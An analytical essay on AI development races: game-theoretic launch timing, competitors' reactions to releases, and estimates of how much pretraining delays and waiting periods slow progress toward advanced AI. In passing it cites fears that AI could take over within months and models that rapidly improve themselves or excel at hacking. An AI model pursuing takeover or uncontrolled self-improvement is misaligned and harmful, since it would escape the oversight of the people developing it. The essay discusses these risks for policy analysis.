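Google's quick reaction to ChatGPT is evidence that one developer's decisions matter to the others. Such reactions also make developers afraid to take longer over safety tests, because a company that expects a rival to launch soon has a reason to launch sooner itself.

Qi set out this mechanism in a mathematical model of two companies. Each company's AI improves with development time, though more and more slowly, and becomes safer as it improves. The company that releases first takes more than half of the market. A company's profit is its market share multiplied by the value of its product, and later profits count for less than earlier ones. If both companies plan to launch on the same day, either would gain by launching slightly earlier. This pushes the launch date earlier until launching first is no more profitable than following the rival later with a better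 product.

A rival can make a company release much sooner. Suppose each company closes about 63% of the remaining gap to a perfect product every year, and profits a year away count for about 10% less. Under Qi's formulas, a company without a rival would wait about 29 months before releasing. If it has one rival and the first to launch takes 60% of the market, the first release comes in less than nine months. If the first to launch takes 80%, the first release comes in two to three months.

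OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT resembles this kind of race, even though Anthropic, the subject of the rumours, was holding back. In such a race, a false belief about a competitor has the same effect as a real competitor, at least until somebody discovers the mistake.

The advantage of going first is an assumption in Qi's model, however, and the history of chatbots only partly supports it. Meta and Character.AI both released chatbots before OpenAI did, but neither took most of the market. Google fell behind at first and later became strong enough to alarm OpenAI. Managers may have overestimated what they would lose by waiting, which would make the race less rational than the one in the model but would not slow it down.

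Qi also found that companies can keep to voluntary commitments if everyone can observe them and detect when somebody breaks them. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 met neither condition, because the company hadn't announced a commitment and OpenAI couldn't see whether it was close to a launch. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a partial remedy for the present race. Companies would publish how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety work and improving their models, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Rivals could then see if a developer slowed down.

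### What rivals did in later cases

Rivals have also reacted quickly to more recent releases, so the response to ChatGPT's launch may not have been a one-off. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, about four months after OpenAI had previewed its own first reasoning model. Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out eleven days after R1, but Altman had said before R1's release that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so R1 can hardly have moved the date much. R1 may have influenced OpenAI's decision to offer a reasoning model for free for the first time.

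R1 also frightened investors, who wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. The largest cloud companies nevertheless spent far more in 2025 than in 2024. R1 apparently affected what American companies offered and charged, but didn't change their direction.

One argument that no single developer matters is that somebody else would soon do the same thing. DeepSeek offered a model comparable to OpenAI's reasoning model only about four months after OpenAI released it, which suggests that rivals are close behind. But DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's release that the approach worked, so its speed is weak evidence of how soon it would have built such a model if OpenAI hadn't done so first.

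In December 2025, OpenAI declared its own code red, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, a strong new model. In a memo, Altman postponed several projects, including advertising, so that more people could work on ChatGPT. He also promised a reasoning model for the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

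As with Google in 2022, the alarm could immediately change staffing and perhaps a release date, but it couldn't have produced the model, because training a leading model takes more than ten days. It is harder to tell whether such alarms also speed up the models after next, because by then each company has had several other reasons to hurry.

Companies have reacted much less visibly to restraint. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, because the model was unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI later estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. There is no clear sign that competitors slowed their research in response. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the general public on 9 June, with added safeguards.

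That doesn't make the restriction a failure. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model, which required a lead over its rivals but not their cooperation. A lead of several months is long enough to give defenders a two-month head start, but too short to allow a long pause.

The US government had more power over the whole field than Anthropic did. Anthropic's decision in April bound only the company. In June 2026, Parekh wrote, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's as well.

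### From six weeks to two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

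The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of two to three days for the effect on dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, added that this was probably a slight underestimate.

The estimate is so low because the group assumed that research would continue during the delay. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding and when it will greatly surpass the best people at nearly all mental tasks. In the model, companies' progress comes from the computing power used to train models, from experiments, and from the work of people and AI systems. Anthropic's delay holds up a single training run, and its researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods for the run that starts in January.

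The company does lose the help that the new model would have given its researchers. For example, if the model would have made them 6% faster, they would lose about two and a half days of progress over six weeks without it. The loss would be greater if the new model were much better at research than the old one, or if other work had to wait for it.

Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A six-week delay in finishing a product may be substantial for Anthropic, which can lose customers and part of its lead. But the delay does little to slow AI development, because the same researchers keep most of their computing power and continue improving the methods that the next model will use.

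The same group estimates that other restrictions have a much larger effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | What has to wait | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Training of one model | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
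| Wait 14 days after every new model | Using it for AI research | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| Wait 60–90 days after every new model | Using it for AI research | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |
| Cap capabilities research at 15% of computing power | Most experiments and training | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

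The first three estimates are Lifland's and the last is Larsen and Dean's. A 14-day wait has a bigger effect than a six-week delay because it recurs with each model, in a period when AI does more and more of the research. But even during the longer wait, researchers still have the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) explained their result this way in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures don't confirm it independently. The ranges around the medians are also wide, and no one has yet watched AI automate its own development from start to finish.

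The figures for the waiting periods assume that companies observe them consistently from early 2027 until AI has taken over the research. If only one company waits, a rival may reach the same capabilities first, and the world gains less time than that company gives up.

Rivals would also have to believe the delay was real before they could respond to it. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between two training runs. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a false claim. In the few days since the announcement, no competitor is known to have matched the delay. In September, OpenAI had held back a model after its own safety tests, but that was too early to be a response.

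### What a few weeks are worth

The strongest reason not to dismiss such short delays is that little time may be left. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Three weeks is about 0.3% of twenty years, but between 6% and 12% of the time Christiano feared was left. Researchers can also use those weeks better than they once could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared studying the dangers of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are full of lessons about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

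This is a better argument for delay now than against ChatGPT's launch. If the launch moved all later progress forward by three weeks, the lost time was in early 2023, when models were weak. Researchers still get as much time with each later generation of models as they would have had, so safety research on advanced models loses little. Parliaments and courts do lose three weeks, because their schedules don't speed up with AI progress. Safety research loses much more if the launch permanently sped up progress, because every later stage is then shorter.

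The argument also does not show that every small delay is worthwhile. Two or three days is only about 1% of six to twelve months. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85, when the driver needed to stop. Lifland also thinks many years of slower progress are necessary, and he sees the 14-day wait as useful partly as practice for something longer.

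A developer can counter that a few weeks' delay isn't worth giving up its influence. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this with hypothetical odds of 80% that things go well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI and 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, stopping alone would lower the overall chance of a good outcome by nearly seven percentage points. The delay would have to raise everyone else's odds by at least that much to make up for it, and three weeks would probably not be enough.

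The 80% figure is the difficulty, because every developer can assume that it is safer than the rest, and several have started companies on that basis. Altman wanted someone other than Google to go first. According to Futurism, Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI after it had taken billions from Microsoft and stopped sharing its technology. Both times, people who worried about who would win the race added another competitor to it.

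A developer's influence on its rivals can also be good or bad. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that Anthropic's example encourages others to race as well as to copy its safety measures. He thought this a poor trade if even the best developer's safety measures are inadequate.

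However, a developer can stay in the field without leading it. Amodei concedes that a company that isn't in front can still draw others towards better practices, though less powerfully. Anthropic's history supports this. It held Claude back in 2022 and believes it lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, yet by September 2026 even a critic like Karpf described it as winning the race. Anthropic kept its influence despite a delay of a few months, though other companies might not recover so well.
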